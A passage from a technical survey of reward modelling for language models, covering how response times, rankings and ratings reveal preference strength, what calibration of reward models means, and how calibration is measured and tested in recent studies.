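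*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption. It sorts comparisons from quickest to slowest within a group where times are comparable, such as the work of one annotator, and trains the score gaps to follow that order. This keeps a slow reader's choices from looking weak next to a fast reader's. However, ranking times within each annotator doesn't show whether one annotator's preferences are stronger than another's, which matters for average utility. The method also learns a single utility function for everyone. In simulations with simulated response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 61 to 83 percent of the data. The language-model experiments used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

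As of May 2026, standard preference datasets for language models did not include response times. Developers would need to record them before anyone could test these methods on the comparisons used to train reward models.

### Rankings of three or more responses

A ranking contains several choices by the same person, so it can reveal patterns that don't show up in separate pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example of summary lengths, two populations had the same win rates, but medium was the first choice of a third of people in one and two thirds in the other. Asking each person for their favourite of the three would tell the populations apart.

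Rankings can also distinguish the 80/20 population from the one in which everyone agrees. Suppose there is a third response that everybody values exactly as much as b, and people choose their favourite with probability proportional to e^utility, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to several options. Response a then comes first for 32 percent of people in the divided population and 26 percent in the population that agrees, although all the pairwise win rates are the same. The percentages differ because the minority in the divided population keep picking a however many alternatives they have.

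This doesn't yet determine the average utility, because many other populations would produce the same 32 percent. A developer also needs an assumption about the population. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary labels mix up the preferences of different subpopulations, and that separating them takes feedback on three options or other richer data. Raheja and Pochhi make the stronger claim that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. That can be true only if the alternative is pairwise choices alone, since repeated answers and response times also provide information that single choices lack.

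*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a precise result for the probit model, in which people's utilities for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise win rates don't determine its means and covariances, but adding people's favourites from sets of three does. The argument first recovers full rankings of three. Everyone who prefers j to k either ranks j first of the three or has the order i, j, k, so

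P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the favourite of the three).

We can then work out the means and covariances from the frequencies of all six orders, once we fix a zero and a unit for utility.

Covariances matter in practice because people who like one short answer tend to like others. But a normal distribution is symmetric, so the probit model, like distributional preference learning, will rank b higher in the 80/20 population no matter how many rankings the developer collects. Three-way data can improve the estimated size of the average difference between any two answers but can't change the sign of that estimate.

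If people always rank responses by utility, without noise, rankings of any length contain no information about how far apart those utilities are.

Developers who already collect rankings and split them into pairs, as InstructGPT's did, could keep each ranking whole without extra labelling. Whole rankings could show whether people who favour one response share other preferences, though rankings from a small team of labellers would reveal little about a wider population.

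### Numerical ratings

The most direct remedy is to ask people for numbers. If s is the score of a response and people rate it u, the expected squared error is

E[(s − u)²] = (s − mean of u)² + variance of u.

Only the first term depends on s, so the best score is the mean rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for least-squares regression in general. The result holds without a Bradley–Terry model, a known β, symmetric disagreement or more than one rating per person.

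Random errors in ratings cancel out if they average zero for every response. This is an advantage over comparisons, where the amount of noise can change which response wins. A generous rater who adds 2 points to everything also does no harm if the developer assigns raters to responses at random, because the average shift is then the same for every response.

A rater who stretches the scale is a bigger problem. If one group gives 1s and 10s where another gives 4s and 6s for the same differences in utility, the first group has more influence on the averages. Least squares recovers the average of the numbers people report, which is average utility only if people use a common unit.

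The scale is also bounded, so a person who gives one response a 10 can't rate a far better one higher. Ratings can therefore compress strong preferences, as the logistic curve does. Wider scales reduce this effect but give people more room to use the numbers in different ways.

People can also exaggerate their ratings. Suppose the 80 percent in the earlier population rate a at 4 and b at 5, while the other 20 percent rate a at 10 and b at 5. The averages are 5.2 for a and 5 for b, which is the correct order. If a quarter of the majority lowered their rating of a from 4 to 2, a's average would fall to 4.8, below b's, although nobody's utilities had changed.

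The eight-grade comparisons that some teams already collect may be a compromise between ratings and binary choices. If developers coded the grades as numbers and fitted score gaps to them by least squares, the fitted gap for a single pair would converge to the average grade. Grades have the same problems as ratings, except that a rater's tendency to score everything high cancels out within each comparison, because the same person judges both responses.

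## What it means for a reward model to be calibrated

With ordinary comparison data, a developer can check whether a reward model's predicted probabilities match people's choices, but can't check the model against average utility. Researchers call the model calibrated if its probabilities match the choices. They also use "calibrated" for several other properties, and a model can have one without the others.

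### Four properties

A reward model's scores imply that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). The model is probability-calibrated if, among all pairs for which it predicts 70 percent, people prefer the first response 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. This definition pools pairs with the same prediction, so a calibrated model can be wrong about every individual pair. For example, if it predicts 73 percent for two equally common pairs with win rates of 58 and 88 percent, it is calibrated but wrong about both.

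Calibration within groups is stricter, because predicted probabilities have to match observed frequencies separately for each group of people or each kind of prompt. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) use weather forecasts in *Calibrated Preference Learning* to show how pooling hides errors. One forecast gives 60 percent for sun, 30 for rain and 10 for snow, and another, equally common, gives 40, 30 and 30. If it rains on 20 percent of days with the first forecast and 40 percent of days with the second, the 30 percent chance of rain is right on average but wrong for each forecast. They point out that pooling age groups with different musical tastes can hide errors in predicted rankings in the same way.

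A third property is that score differences are proportional to differences in average utility, so a gap twice as large means twice the difference in average benefit. A developer who treats scores as measures of benefit relies on this property, but anonymous single comparisons can't establish it in general.

The fourth property, pairwise calibration, applies to a set of reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives the functions weights that add up to 1. Each function counts as a vote for whichever response it scores higher, so only the order of its scores matters. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses a and b, the total weight of the functions that score a higher equals the share of people who prefer a. The error is the expected squared difference between that weight and that share, over prompts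 and pairs of responses from the starting model.

All four describe trained models, whereas classification calibration is a property of a loss. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but the reward gap that minimizes it is 1 however large the majority, and the logistic formula always converts that gap into a 73 percent preference probability.

### Which properties imply which

In the earlier 80/20 population, response a is worse than b by 1 for 80 percent of people and better by 5 for the rest. The table applies the four definitions to this pair, with the responses presented in random order.

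| Reward model | Predicted win rate of a | Calibrated overall | Calibrated in each group | Matches average utility | Pairwise calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 50% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| b ahead by 0.35 | 41.4% | Yes | No | No | No |
| a ahead by 0.2 | 55.0% | No | No | Yes | No |
| A separate reward for each group, weighted 80 to 20 | 26.9% and 99.3% | Yes | Yes | Yes, after averaging | No |
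| Two rewards, one favouring a (weight 41.4%) and one favouring b (58.6%) | 41.4% | Yes | No | Not determined | Yes |

A reward model that gives every response the same score is useless, but it passes the first two tests. It predicts that each response has a 50% chance of winning, and when the responses are in random order, the first one does win half the time in any group. Preference datasets store the chosen response first, so a developer who forgot to shuffle the order within each pair would find that the first response always wins. The logistic loss does penalise this model on any pair where opinion isn't evenly split.

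The model that predicts 41.4 percent matches the population's overall win rate but not that of either group, since the groups choose a over b 26.9 and 99.3 percent of the time. It also ranks b first, although a has the higher average utility. Putting a ahead by 0.2 corrects the ranking, but the predicted win rate for a is then above 50 percent and stays there if the gap is multiplied by any positive number. So no single set of scores can match both the choices and the average utility here.

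If the developer knows which group each person belongs to, a separate reward for each group can match both. Calibration in each group then implies calibration overall, because if 70 percent predictions come true 70 percent of the time in each group, they also do so in the groups combined. The average gap is also correct, but only because people within each group share the same utilities. If the developer had instead divided people by age, and each age group contained the same 80/20 mix, the 41.4 percent model would be calibrated in every age group and still rank the responses in the opposite order from their average utility.

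A model can also be calibrated within each group and still be wrong about disagreement that changes direction from pair to pair. Suppose that 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, equally large group prefer a on one pair, and that the percentages are reversed on another pair. A model that gives 70 percent to both pairs is calibrated in each group, although it is off by 20 percentage points for each group on each pair.

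If the developer uses a pairwise calibrated set's vote shares as probabilities, the set is also calibrated overall, because its vote shares match the population's preferences on every pair. A set can be calibrated overall without being pairwise calibrated. For example, two reward functions with opposite rankings and equal weights predict 50 percent for every pair, which can be right on average but wrong for individual pairs.

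The fourth row shows that even people's true utilities needn't be pairwise calibrated. Only 20 percent of the weight favours a, but a wins 41.4 percent of comparisons. More than half of the choices for a are slips by majority members who value b more. Halpern and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed preference on every pair, so their definition doesn't account for slips. A set that matches the recorded split therefore treats those slips as real preferences for a.

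Matching every pairwise win rate also doesn't guarantee correct predictions about longer rankings. Thies and colleagues prove that calibration for full rankings implies calibration for pairs, but not the reverse. In the earlier example of summary lengths, scores of 0.69 for medium and zero for the others match every win rate. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, then predicts that half of readers like medium best, but the true share is a third.

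### When minimising the logistic loss gives calibration

Suppose a reward model scores the first response 2 points above the second in some pairs, which implies an 88 percent chance that people prefer the first, but people prefer it in only 73 percent of those pairs. Shrinking the gap to 1, which corresponds to 73 percent, would lower the expected logistic loss. If the developer's class of models includes this corrected version, the original doesn't minimize the expected loss over the population. With unlimited data, training therefore produces a calibrated model if the class includes every correction of this kind.

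Giving each response its own free score isn't always enough to match every win rate, because changing the score gap for one pair changes the gaps for others. In the population where 60 percent of people rank response a first and the other 40 percent rank it last, the best-fitting scores miss every win rate by about 14 percentage points, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A network that takes both responses as input could avoid this error.

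A less flexible class still guarantees something. If it allows the developer to multiply all scores by a common factor, the loss at the optimum can't change with that factor, so

average of (predicted win rate − actual win rate) · gap = 0.

In the example, the model's errors are −14, +14 and −14 percentage points on gaps of −0.14, 1.03 and 1.17. The products of each error and its gap sum to zero, so the scale is right on average even though every prediction is wrong.

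With finite data, the scale of the rewards can be wrong. If each training pair has only one label, a network can memorise the labels and keep lowering its training loss by widening the gaps between rewards, so its predictions on new pairs become too extreme. Doubling every gap would turn a predicted preference probability of 73 percent into 88 percent without changing the ranking, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

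Temperature scaling is the standard fix for miscalibration. The developer divides all scores by one positive number T, chosen to minimise the logistic loss on comparisons not used in training. If training has doubled every gap between scores, dividing by T = 2 returns the gaps to their correct size. Dividing by a positive number never changes which response ranks higher.

A single temperature can't correct a model that is underconfident on some prompts and overconfident on others. Suppose a model predicts 73 percent for all pairs, but the correct figures are 88 percent for questions about tax and 58 percent for poems. If the two kinds are equally common, the best single temperature is 1, which leaves both predictions wrong. Since the developer can see which kind each prompt is, using separate temperatures of about 0.5 for tax and 3 for poems would fix this.

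Giving each group its own temperature doesn't help in the 80/20 population. Dividing the fitted gap of −0.35 by a temperature of 0.35 gives the majority's gap of −1. Matching the minority's gap of +5 would require a negative temperature, which would reverse the ranking.

Temperature scaling also cannot turn calibrated scores into average utilities, because it multiplies every gap by the same factor. In the earlier populations with two equal groups and an average utility difference of 1, disagreement between the groups shrank the fitted gap from 1.00 to as little as 0.08. If a dataset contained pairs with each of these gaps, no single factor would make the gaps equal.

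### Score scale and the KL penalty

Errors in the scale of a reward model's scores matter when training uses a KL penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient λ. A developer who switches to a more confident reward model and keeps λ fixed therefore effectively weakens the penalty. Tuning λ can compensate for a uniform error of scale, but not for one that varies by topic, such as when a model is overconfident on poems and underconfident on tax questions.

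At λ = 1, a model that starts out equally likely to write either of two responses ends up writing each at its predicted win rate. If the model starts out favoring one response, the rates no longer match. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer response a. A model that starts out writing a 10 percent of the time ends up writing it 23 percent of the time, and one that starts at 90 percent ends up at 96 percent.

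Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this as a bias in RLHF itself, because it remains even when the reward model describes preferences perfectly. They work out which penalty would avoid it. Let R(π) be an amount added to the score of a response that the model writes with probability π. At the optimum, score + R(π) + π · R′(π) must be the same for every response, or the model could gain by moving probability from one to another. Matching requires π to be proportional to e^score, which means that the score equals ln π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

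R(π) + π · R′(π) = −ln π + constant.

The solution is R(π) = −ln π, up to terms that don't affect the best policy. Its average is the entropy of the model's output, so adding it rewards variety. This is equivalent to using a KL penalty with λ = 1 and a uniform starting model, so ordinary RLHF does not match predicted preferences in general.

A uniform distribution over text is a poor starting point, because most strings of words are meaningless. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-1.3B, with the entropy term, it often wrote unnatural text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. They then applied the method only to responses that resemble natural language. With this version, the KL divergence from the reward model's preferences was 0.68 instead of 1.16 for OPT-1.3B, and 1.57 instead of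 2.23 for Llama-2-7B. These figures measure agreement with a reward model, whose preferences might differ from people's.

Even if a reward model matches pairwise preferences perfectly, how often a policy produces each answer can depend on how many versions of each answer exist. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer one short answer to each of ten nearly identical long ones. A policy that samples answers in proportion to e^score produces the short answer only 21 percent of the time, because each of the ten long answers is counted at full weight.

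### Whether a model should match the split of opinion

Xiao and colleagues want a model to match the split in labelers' choices only for prompts without a single correct answer. Otherwise, if 27 percent of labelers chose a wrong sum by mistake, the model would give that wrong sum 27 percent of the time.

For matters of taste, they argue that a model should not ignore 49 percent of people because 51 percent prefer something else. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But a single answer sampled from a matching model recommends one dish and doesn't reveal the split. A model that estimated the percentages would serve the chain better.

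*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues on grounds of fairness that a model's outputs should reflect how people's preferences are split. The paper argues that if three voters prefer one response and two prefer another, producing the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent is more balanced than always producing the one the majority prefers.

Matching can satisfy fewer users, though, when a model doesn't know who is asking. If 73 percent of users want a short answer and the rest want a long one, always giving the short answer satisfies 73 percent. Matching satisfies 0.73² + 0.27², or 61 percent. The minority's chance of getting what they want rises from zero to 27 percent, while the majority's falls from 100 to 73. Whether this is fairer depends on how much each group loses from the wrong answer, which the split doesn't measure.

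Exact matching is also impossible for many populations. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proves that a distribution over responses can reproduce every win rate only if a single Bradley–Terry model fits them all. For other populations, it proposes dividing people into groups that each fit such a model, finding each group's matching distribution, and averaging these distributions, weighted by group size. The paper states that the average doesn't depend on how the people are grouped, and proves that ordinary reward modelling sometimes fails to produce it.

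The summary example casts doubt on that uniqueness claim. Its whole population fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives medium summaries half of the output and the other two lengths a quarter each. But the paper's own example includes a group of one voter, and if we treat every person as a separate group, each length gets a third. The claim holds under the stronger condition that each group's full rankings fit the extended model for several options. The target is then the share of people who rank each response first, which win rates can't determine.

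### Using several reward functions

Developers can use a pairwise calibrated set of reward functions to respect a split in opinion in ways other than random sampling. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model on each reward function. The developer could then show users a range of answers, combine them into a consensus statement, or select the model that fits a user's stated preference. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching opinion, though they warn that an answer that seems neutral can still be biased.

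A small set of reward functions can come close to matching the population's preferences. Suppose we pick k people at random and use each person's preferences as one reward function. If a share p of the population prefers a to b, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions therefore has an average squared error across pairs of at most 0.01, which is a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points.

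Finding a suitable set is harder, since a developer doesn't observe anyone's complete preferences. For one prompt with m responses, the number of functions needed for a perfect set grows only as m². Yet Halpern and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-hard even if the developer knows every win rate. In practice, they train reward models one at a time, fitting each to the part of the split that the earlier ones missed. This requires several people's labels on each pair.

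In their tests, sets of two to four models matched the splits better than any single function could. This comparison favours sets because it treats a single function as predicting unanimous agreement on every pair, when the same function could use the logistic formula to predict, for example, a 73 to 27 split.

They also worry that a calibrated set could contain extreme functions that most people would reject. They prove that a developer can remove these outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people are divided. In MultiPref, one of their datasets, 63 percent of annotators side with the majority on average, so even the best single function contradicts about 37 percent of judgments. With that much disagreement, the theorem allows the remaining set a squared error of about 0.35, which is worse than the error of at most 0.25 from a set split evenly on every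 pair.

The functions in a calibrated set needn't correspond to real groups. The two populations of summary readers described earlier have identical win rates, so a set that describes either one is perfectly calibrated for both. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim to match the observed splits without reconstructing the people who produced them.

### Disagreement and lack of data

A prediction of 50 percent can mean that people are divided or that the model lacks evidence. If 10,000 comparisons of a pair split evenly, opinion is close to even, but if only ten do, the standard error is 16 percentage points and a clear majority may still prefer one response. A model may also be unable to predict which response people prefer on unfamiliar prompts, even when people agree strongly. If the responses in each pair are randomly ordered, predicting 50 percent for all of these prompts is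 calibrated, because people prefer the first response about half the time.

More data would reduce the model's uncertainty but not the disagreement between people. To estimate the model's uncertainty, a developer can train several models on different samples of the comparisons and see how much their predictions vary. If the predictions vary because data are scarce, they should converge as the samples grow.

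Distributional preference learning represents the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's score with a distribution that should remain spread out even with unlimited data, if people differ. In the version with a mean μ and variance s² for each response, the loss when a person picks a over b is

−ln Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(s²(a) + s²(b)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction compares the difference in means with the combined spread, so a large spread brings the predicted win rate closer to 50 percent. Another version gives probabilities to a fixed list of possible utilities. It adds up the chances of all combinations in which a's utility is higher, and counts ties as half a win.

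They also compute r², the variance of the means across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. A low r² suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices. They tested this on a dataset in which labelers judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without recording which criterion the labelers had used for each pair.

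A developer can also use the distribution to avoid divisive responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the version with a fixed list of utilities then preferred the harmful answer 13 percent of the time instead of 32 percent, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. But the same rule would penalise any response that strongly divides people, such as information about the Pell Grant, which most of the imagined customers don't want and a few badly need.

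The learned variance isn't the variance of people's utilities, because the model treats two responses' utilities as independent draws. Suppose half the population values a at 1 and b at 0, while the other half values them at 11 and 10. If people choose without noise, everyone picks a. The model can fit this only if its spread is very small relative to the difference in means, even though each response's utility has a variance of 25 across people.

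Noise causes the opposite error. If everyone values a exactly 1 above b and chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a wins 73 percent of the time. To match that rate with means 1 apart and equal standard deviations, the model has to give each response a standard deviation of 1.15, although people don't disagree at all. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 wouldn't change the predictions, so the data don't fix the unit either. Interpreting the variance as utility variance requires assumptions about noise, the unit, and how people's utilities for different responses are related.

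In some newer methods, the spread of the reward distribution has two meanings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability distribution over a fixed scale of ratings, again with independent draws. The paper interprets a wide distribution as low confidence, but also presents the distribution as a way to capture disagreement among annotators. A developer who sees a wide distribution therefore can't tell whether to collect more labels or accept that annotators disagree.

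Its loss can also create spread when neither explanation applies, because it counts a tie as a win for neither response. If people are indifferent between two responses, giving both the same single rating produces an infinite loss. The loss is lowest when ties never happen and each response wins half the time, for example if one always gets a middle rating and the other gets the top or bottom rating with equal probability.

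## How calibration is tested and what the tests find

A calibration test compares a reward model's predicted probabilities with labels not used in training. The result depends on how the tester summarises the errors, and even more on whether the labels record people's choices or a designated correct answer.

### Summarising the errors

Suppose we test a reward model on 1,000 new comparisons and list the higher-scoring response first in each pair. The model's predicted probability that the first response is preferred takes one of four values, each for 250 comparisons.

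| Predicted win rate of the favourite | Actual win rate | Error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 5 points | 0.243 | 0.678 |
| 65% | 75% | 10 points | 0.198 | 0.586 |
| 75% | 65% | 10 points | 0.238 | 0.672 |
| 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.183 | 0.640 |
| Average | 70% | 10 points | 0.215 | 0.644 |

A reliability diagram plots predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first two points lie above the diagonal because the model is underconfident there, and the last two lie below it because the model is overconfident there.

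The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The tester sorts predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons. With ten bins of equal width, each prediction in the table has its own bin and the ECE is 0.10. With five bins, the predictions of 65 and 75 percent share a bin. Their average prediction and observed frequency are both 70 percent, so their errors cancel and the ECE falls to 0.05. With a single bin, the ECE is 0.025.

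Narrow bins can instead exaggerate miscalibration, because each holds few comparisons. If the true probability is 70 percent, the observed frequency in a bin of 50 comparisons will differ from it by about 5 points on average, so the ECE can be well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the favourite wins and 0 if it loses. Log loss is the logistic loss used in training. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probability. If the prediction is q and the win rate is η, the expected Brier score is

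(q − η)² + η(1 − η).

The second term comes from disagreement between people, and no model can remove it. A model that predicted all four win rates exactly would still have a Brier score of 0.204 and a log loss of 0.596.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. If the responses in each pair are in random order, a model that always predicts 50 percent has an ECE of zero, which is better than that of the model in the table. Its Brier score of 0.25 and log loss of 0.693 are both worse than that model's.

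The measures can also rank serious methods differently. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty in simulated robot control. Their method had the lowest ECE, but an ensemble of separately trained networks had a lower Brier score. They ran this comparison on one walking task with three random seeds, so both rankings are uncertain.

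### The order of the responses

A perfectly calibrated model can look miscalibrated if the tester lists the preferred response first in every pair. Suppose a model gives its favourite in each pair a 70 percent chance of being preferred and is right 70 percent of the time. It gives the first response a 70 percent chance in 70 percent of pairs and a 30 percent chance in the rest, but the observed frequency in both bins is 100 percent. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.42 instead of 0.

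The tester can avoid this by plotting the model's confidence in its favourite against how often the favourite wins, as in the table. That confidence is never below 50 percent, so the left half of the diagram is empty. Zhou and Biyik's diagrams cover only half the probability scale, which they attribute to always storing the preferred item second.

If the model gives each response a single score, leaving half of the probability range empty loses no information, because a 30 percent chance that a is preferred to b is the same prediction as a 70 percent chance that b is preferred to a. A language model that reads both responses together may favour whichever comes second, so its calibration can differ between the two halves. Shuffling the order of the responses lets the tester detect this difference.

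### What the labels record

Suppose people split 73 to 27 on every pair, and a benchmark labels the majority's choice correct. A model that predicts 73 percent for every majority choice matches the population exactly, but its ECE on the benchmark is 0.27 because the choice it rates higher is always labelled correct. A model that predicts 100 percent has an ECE of zero on the benchmark and 0.27 against people's choices. Correctness labels test whether a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, and a model can score well on that test by ignoring disagreement.

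One choice per pair, each from a randomly chosen person, is enough to test calibration across the population. But errors on individual pairs can cancel, as in the earlier example of a model that predicts 73 percent for two pairs with win rates of 58 and 88 percent.

Two votes per pair, from different people, reveal the problem. Code each vote as 1 or 0, and for each pair calculate

(prediction − first vote) · (prediction − second vote).

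Because the votes are independent, this product averages (q − η)², the squared distance between q and the true win rate η. In the example the average is 0.0225, which corresponds to an error of 15 percentage points. The product from a single pair is very noisy, so the tester needs many pairs, but not many votes on each.

Simulated labels need the same scrutiny, because the right confidence depends on how they were generated. Zhou and Biyik describe their labels in the main text as random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, but in an appendix as always favouring the item with the higher total reward. Under the second description, the right confidence is 100 percent for every pair with unequal rewards, so a model that had learned the true rewards would look underconfident. None of the five methods fitted crowdsourced human labels well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had differing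 preferences, which their methods were not designed to represent.

### Confidence on reward-model benchmarks

Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt in the categories they used has four responses, one of them correct. They used the extension of Bradley–Terry to several options to convert each model's scores into the probability that each response is the best. Their appendix gives this probability as a response's score divided by the sum of the four scores, but reward scores can be negative, so the formula makes sense only if "score" there means e^score. They pooled the four predictions from every prompt and calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins.

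Because of the pooling, an uninformative model can score well on ECE. A model that gives all four responses 25 percent has an ECE of exactly zero, because one response in four is correct. In practice, better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the ranking by ECE did not exactly match the leaderboard. The match was closest for safety and for whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because a small slip can ruin an answer. The benchmark does not record disagreement between people, so none of these results concern it.

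In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, WildReward, on ordinary conversations instead of comparisons. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral level and trained WildReward on 186,000 examples to predict which of the other four applied. Its score is the expected level, from 1 to 4.

To test calibration, they used RM-Bench, a benchmark with a designated better response in each pair. They converted the margin between two scores into a confidence with

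confidence = σ(a · margin + b),

and chose a and b to fit half of the test data, a step called Platt scaling. On the other half, WildReward's ECE was 2.76 percent, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM, an older reward model. For the conversion to work, the margin presumably ignores which response is the designated one. Otherwise every label would be "correct" and the fit could raise b without limit.

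Some refitting was reasonable because WildReward's scores aren't log-odds. A margin of 0.2 would mean a confidence of only 55 percent under the usual formula, but predictions with margins above 0.2 were right 87 percent of the time. But the 2.76 percent figure describes the scores after a correction tuned to RM-Bench. Later training with a KL penalty would use the raw scores, and the figure doesn't show that their scale is right.

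ECE can be low after Platt scaling even if the margins are uninformative. If they were pure noise, the fit would set *a* near zero and choose *b* so that every confidence equalled the overall accuracy. The 87 percent accuracy is better evidence for WildReward because it covers about half of the predictions. Overall accuracy was 77 or 78 percent, depending on model size, so the other half must have been right only about 67 to 70 percent of the time.

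Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, which they call global calibration. On 948 new conversations, WildReward gave higher scores to responses that satisfied users than to those that didn't, and did so more reliably than conventional reward models. The comparison favours WildReward because the same kind of automatic sorting produced both its training labels and the test labels, and because conventional reward models never learn from comparisons between prompts.

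### People's own rankings

Thies and colleagues also tested simpler models on people's own rankings. One dataset has 170 survey respondents' rankings of six German political parties, and the other has 602 rankings of 15 films, derived from star ratings. The models predicted each ranking from other information, such as respondents' answers to survey questions.

The method with the best calibration on pairs trained a separate classifier for every pair of items. When the researchers fitted one score per item to its probabilities for all the pairs, calibration became poor. Both versions started from the same pairwise predictions, so the loss of calibration came from reducing them to scores. An ordinary reward model also gives each item a single score, but these experiments used small networks and decision trees on survey data, and a language model might lose more or less calibration.

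ECE becomes hard to interpret for longer rankings. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, so most predicted probabilities are tiny, and so are their absolute errors, even when a prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. Thies and colleagues recommend testing pairs first, then triples only if the pairs pass. They consider an ECE above about 0.1 on pairs enough to rule out calibration on longer rankings.

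### Judges trained to state a split

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human labellers. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such judges to write down the share of a population that would prefer the second of two responses. They compared two ways to allocate 50,000 labels.

In the first, 5,000 prompts had ten votes each, and the judge learned by imitation to write the average vote. In the second, 50,000 prompts had one vote each, and the judge learned by reinforcement. If it stated a probability p and the vote was y, the Brier version paid a reward of

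1 − (p − y)².

When a share η of people prefer the second response, a judge that states probability p for that preference gets an expected reward of 1 − (p − η)² − η(1 − η), which is highest at p = η. A judge can therefore learn the split from one vote per prompt. If 73 percent of people prefer the second response, stating 73 percent gives an average reward of 0.80, while stating 100 percent gives 0.73.

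In the log version, the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge had given to the recorded vote, with p first limited to between 0.001 and 0.999. This version penalizes false certainty much more. With the same split, the average reward is −0.58 for stating 73 percent and −1.87 for stating 99.9 percent. In both versions, an answer without a readable probability received the lowest possible reward.

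The researchers trained two small language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested them on 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. The squared error in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the share of votes.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: Brier | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from output probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
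| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Ten votes on 5,000 prompts | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| One vote on 50,000 prompts, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| One vote on 50,000 prompts, log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error and Brier score on both models. Li and colleagues suggest that the log reward's heavy penalties made training unstable. On Gemma, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, has a lower ECE than any of the trained judges, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim that they beat every baseline on every metric.

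Collecting one vote on each of many prompts may be a better use of a labelling budget than collecting ten votes on each of fewer prompts. But the comparison behind this conclusion also used a different training algorithm for each dataset. A fair test would use the same algorithm for both.

The Brier scores in the table probably don't measure agreement with the split. Scores calculated from the individual votes would all exceed the squared error by the same amount, the average variance of the votes on a prompt, but on Gemma the excess ranges from 0.018 to 0.039. Scoring predictions against the majority verdict could explain this pattern. In that case the Brier column measures confidence in the majority side, and the squared error is the better guide to the split. By that measure the best judge is still far off, with a squared error of 0.076, which corresponds to 28 percentage points. Sampling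 noise in ten votes can explain at most 0.025 of the squared error, which leaves an error of at least 23 points.

The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, another language model, playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned to predict Gemini's simulation of human disagreement. The one test with human labels used PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three human votes each, and measured how often the judges agreed with the majority. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed 73 percent of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 66 percent. A judge that always reported 100 percent confidence could have done equally well, so this result supports the judges' accuracy but doesn't test their probabilities against human votes.

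Training also reduced sensitivity to the order of the responses. Before training, Qwen's stated verdict favored the same response in both orders only 50 percent of the time. After training with the Brier reward, it did so 90 percent of the time. Temperature scaling, which can't reverse a verdict, barely changed this consistency.

### Errors that pooling hides

In the 80/20 population, the model that predicts 41.4 percent for everyone has an ECE of zero but is off by 14 percentage points for the majority and 58 for the minority. A tester can find these errors only if the records include each person's group or a proxy for it.

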